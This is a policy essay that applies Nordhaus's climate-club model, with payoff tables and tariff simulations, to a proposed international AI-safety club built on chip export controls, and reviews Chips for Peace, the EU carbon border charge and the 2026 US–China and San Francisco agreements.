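The United States withholds advanced chips from China mainly to stay ahead of it. It could instead sell them to any country that adopts certain AI safety rules, and refuse them to the rest. This would create a club, a group whose members accept a common duty and penalise or exclude those who do not. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) sets out the best-known design for a climate club, which uses a tariff as the penalty.

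### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut emissions. Each unit of effort gives every country a benefit of 1, and a country that makes e units of effort loses e²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit, because it would lose more than it gained from any further effort. Coalition members also count the benefits to one another, so in a coalition of four, each makes four units. The table leaves out the benefit from the efforts of countries outside the coalition, which a member gets whether it stays or leaves.

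| Countries in the coalition | Effort by each member | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

In a coalition of four or more, each member does better by leaving and benefiting from the others' efforts. Nordhaus, using similar assumptions, also finds that only coalitions of two or three countries are stable. Ten countries would form five pairs and make a fifth of the effort that would be best for them all.

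### What a tariff changes

Members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which they can reach through taxes or tradable permits. They also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The table gives his estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars a year at 2011 prices, when the other rich countries have joined and the tariff is 4 per cent.

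| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

Without the tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With them, it is $44.1 billion better off inside.

The tariff could also influence a government that cares little about the future, because the loss of trade is immediate. Even if the United States ignored climate damage completely, joining would be worth $40.7 billion a year more than staying out. But much of this comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders, and that gain shrinks as they join. If the United States were the last outsider and the tariff were 2 per cent, staying out would cost it $10 billion a year in trade. It would save $11.6 billion a year on emissions cuts, but only $8.2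 billion once climate damage is counted. The tariff would therefore be enough to make it join only if its government counted that damage.

Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined without a tariff.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | The club achieves all the possible gains with a tariff of 3% or more |
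| $25 | 18% | The same |
| $50 | 36% | It achieves nearly all the gains with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even with a tariff of 10% |

With a target carbon price of $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions. The club then has few members, so its tariffs do little harm to outsiders. At medium tariff rates, the world's average carbon price ends up lower than it would with a $50 target. An AI club that demanded a complete halt to development might fail for the same reason.

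The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wants to change trade law to forbid them from doing so. Without such a change, retaliation is likely. When the United States raised its tariffs on China in April 2025, China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent within ten days.

### The EU's carbon border charge

No group of countries has tried Nordhaus's uniform tariff. The G7 set up a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no penalties. The European Union has come closest with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which Bourany (2024) describes as a tariff that rises with the carbon content of imported goods. The mechanism has applied since January 2026 and covers steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

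Suppose making a tonne of imported steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the EU's carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the EU's border charge applies in full, in 2034, the importer will owe €160. If the exporting country already charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer will owe only €100, and the exporting country's government will collect the other €60. Other governments therefore have a reason to adopt their own carbon price.

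Some countries have moved in that direction. Turkey passed a law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, partly to protect its exporters from the charge. Britain announced a similar border charge for 2027. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it had planned to do so for years. Others have resisted the charge. India called it unfair, Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, and the United States got the EU to promise more flexibility in applying it.

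It is too early to judge the effect on emissions. The charge starts at a small fraction of its full level, and under rules from 2025 importers don't start paying the 2026 charge until February 2027. Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to achieve little, because they affect only the carbon in traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a border charge would hardly affect its coal plants. The EU designed its charge mainly to stop industry from moving abroad, whereas Nordhaus's tariff is meant to bring countries into an agreement.

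### Would a club work for AI?

A club needs a benefit it can withhold, a penalty it can impose with little harm to its members, and members large enough to matter. It also has to be stable, meaning that no member wants to leave.

Avoiding an AI catastrophe would benefit outsiders as well as members, so a club has to offer something that only members get. It could offer chips, cloud computing and the best closed models, but this works only if outsiders want them. China is trying to replace American chips with its own, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China still loses a good deal by being excluded, but exclusion becomes less of a threat as its own chips improve. Countries without a chip industry have more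 to gain from joining.

Refusing to sell chips is less attractive than a tariff for the countries imposing it, because a tariff raises revenue and an export ban gives up sales. The loss is small while demand for chips exceeds supply, but retaliation could make it larger. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need.

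The potential members are large enough to impose the penalty. O'Keefe (2024) estimates in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. But the club may not remove the danger, since an accident in a country that never joined could still harm its members.

Stability may be the hardest condition to meet, because the United States has the most control over chips and is also home to the developers who most need to obey the rules. If it broke them, the other members could hardly cut it off from its own chips. The Netherlands could in theory withhold lithography machines, and Taiwan could withhold chip production, but the Netherlands is a NATO ally and Taiwan depends on American military support.

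### Chips in exchange for safety rules

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, named his proposal after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered other countries help with nuclear energy. Members of Chips for Peace would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier developers. A model without dangerous capabilities would stay under ordinary national law, and a dangerous one would face common rules on whether and how its developer could deploy it.
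- They would share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members, through subsidised access to models, computing capacity, training or cash.
- They would stop non-members from getting high-risk models, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

A central body would set the standards, and each government would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and models. O'Keefe compares this to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. A 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the task force's "grey list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. So a club can hurt a country without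 a binding treaty, at least when banks and investors act on the listing.

Sharing benefits could attract members but also create disputes. Nordhaus warns that a coalition that can divide its gains in any way it likes is unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. But Wasil and colleagues point out that the international bodies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons, which have 178 and 193 members, both help members with peaceful uses of the technology. O'Keefe worries that a country might take the benefits and then leave, keeping the chips and model weights. Renting out access would reduce this risk, since the supplier could cut off access.

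O'Keefe acknowledges other problems, including that compliance is hard to verify. The scheme also works best if private companies build the most advanced systems, because governments may regulate their own military projects less strictly.

An AI club could restrict access to its members' markets instead of to chips. Regroup Playbook, a newsletter, suggests learning from civil aviation, where countries agree on safety standards and handle commercial disputes in separate deals. Under the 1944 aviation treaty, a country has to recognise another's aircraft certificates only if they meet minimum standards. Members of an AI club could similarly ban the sale in their markets of models that hadn't passed safety tests. This would give Chinese developers a reason to comply without depriving China of chips. But it would do nothing about models that developers used only internally, and little about models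 that people can download.

American policy has given more weight to alliances than to safety rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, embargoed countries such as China and Russia would have got no chips, and most countries would have been in between. A country's place depended largely on its relationship with the United States, not on how it regulated AI developers. The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise recommended building secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

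### What governments signed in 2026

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an existing AI club. The United States launched it in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on suppliers that could put pressure on them. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign that day, although UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that US officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards.

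The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, does not require members to test models or report accidents, although an editorial in The National, an Emirati newspaper, presents it as a step towards regulating AI. Members promise to protect technology and infrastructure from theft, hostile control and disruption. For now, the declaration protects supply chains and the members' technological lead. Safety rules might come later, since one of the five planned working groups will deal with security and resilience.

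It also gives members little that outsiders lack. The chip rule that the United States announced the next day requires licences for shipments to Singapore, which had just signed. On 20 November, Trump said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, though he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Such a ban would remove one of the main reasons for a country like the United Arab Emirates to join.

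In September, Finland and Norway led a declaration at the United Nations that called for AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control". It asked governments to work through the UN and consider whether the world needs a new AI institution. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* counts 20 countries and the EU as supporters, while Regroup Playbook counts more than 30. The United States, China and India did not sign. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the one in San Francisco, so countries do not have to choose between them.

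| Agreement | Safety duty | Penalty for outsiders | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN declaration, September | A call for human control, with no binding duty | None | Safety |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | None yet, beyond a plan to exchange warnings | None | Safety |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | None | None in the text, though the United States has its own export controls | Protecting supply chains and a lead |
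| US–China understanding on military AI, November | Human involvement in major military decisions, with no written text | None | Safety |

None of these is a club in Nordhaus's sense. The safety agreements penalise nobody, and the American penalties don't depend on whether a country regulates AI safety.

### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". But later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

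The talks stalled after Trump took office. They revived in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue, and in September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

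After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

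Trump's own comments point in different directions. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI.)

The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), so officials relied on direct contact. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. A government cannot warn another about an accident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI did not acknowledge its role in the Hugging Face attack until eight days after the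 attack ended.

### A club without China, or a deal with it

A club without China could still make the world safer if its members became more careful. In the earlier example of five developers, if four become more careful, the total risk falls unless the fifth, the outsider, responds by raising its own risk from 2 per cent to more than about 9 per cent.

But this assumes that the members become more careful. A group that restricts China's access to chips and lets its own developers race gives China a reason to hurry without reducing anyone else's risk. It could also lead to a rival bloc. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". China has proposed its own international organisation for AI cooperation, and developers in Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on its open models.

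In the coalition example, two countries can form a stable pair without penalising outsiders, which offers some hope for a smaller agreement. A pair achieves little in climate policy because even China and the United States together produce less than half of the world's greenhouse gases. But an AI agreement between those two countries could cover most frontier development from the start.

Two countries can also enforce an agreement more easily than two hundred. If one cheats, the other can resume development. In a large group, the same response would punish members that had kept their promises, which is why Nordhaus relies on tariffs. But the threat to resume development works only if each country can detect cheating quickly and believes that mutual restraint is worth more than a lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, the former US official,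 thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the two countries can agree on.

A US–China agreement would eventually need other members, because cheaper training and open models will spread today's capabilities to other countries. Recruiting them would be easier if both the US and China supplied chips only to countries that accepted the rules. For now, each would probably suspect the other of using such rules to gain an advantage. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
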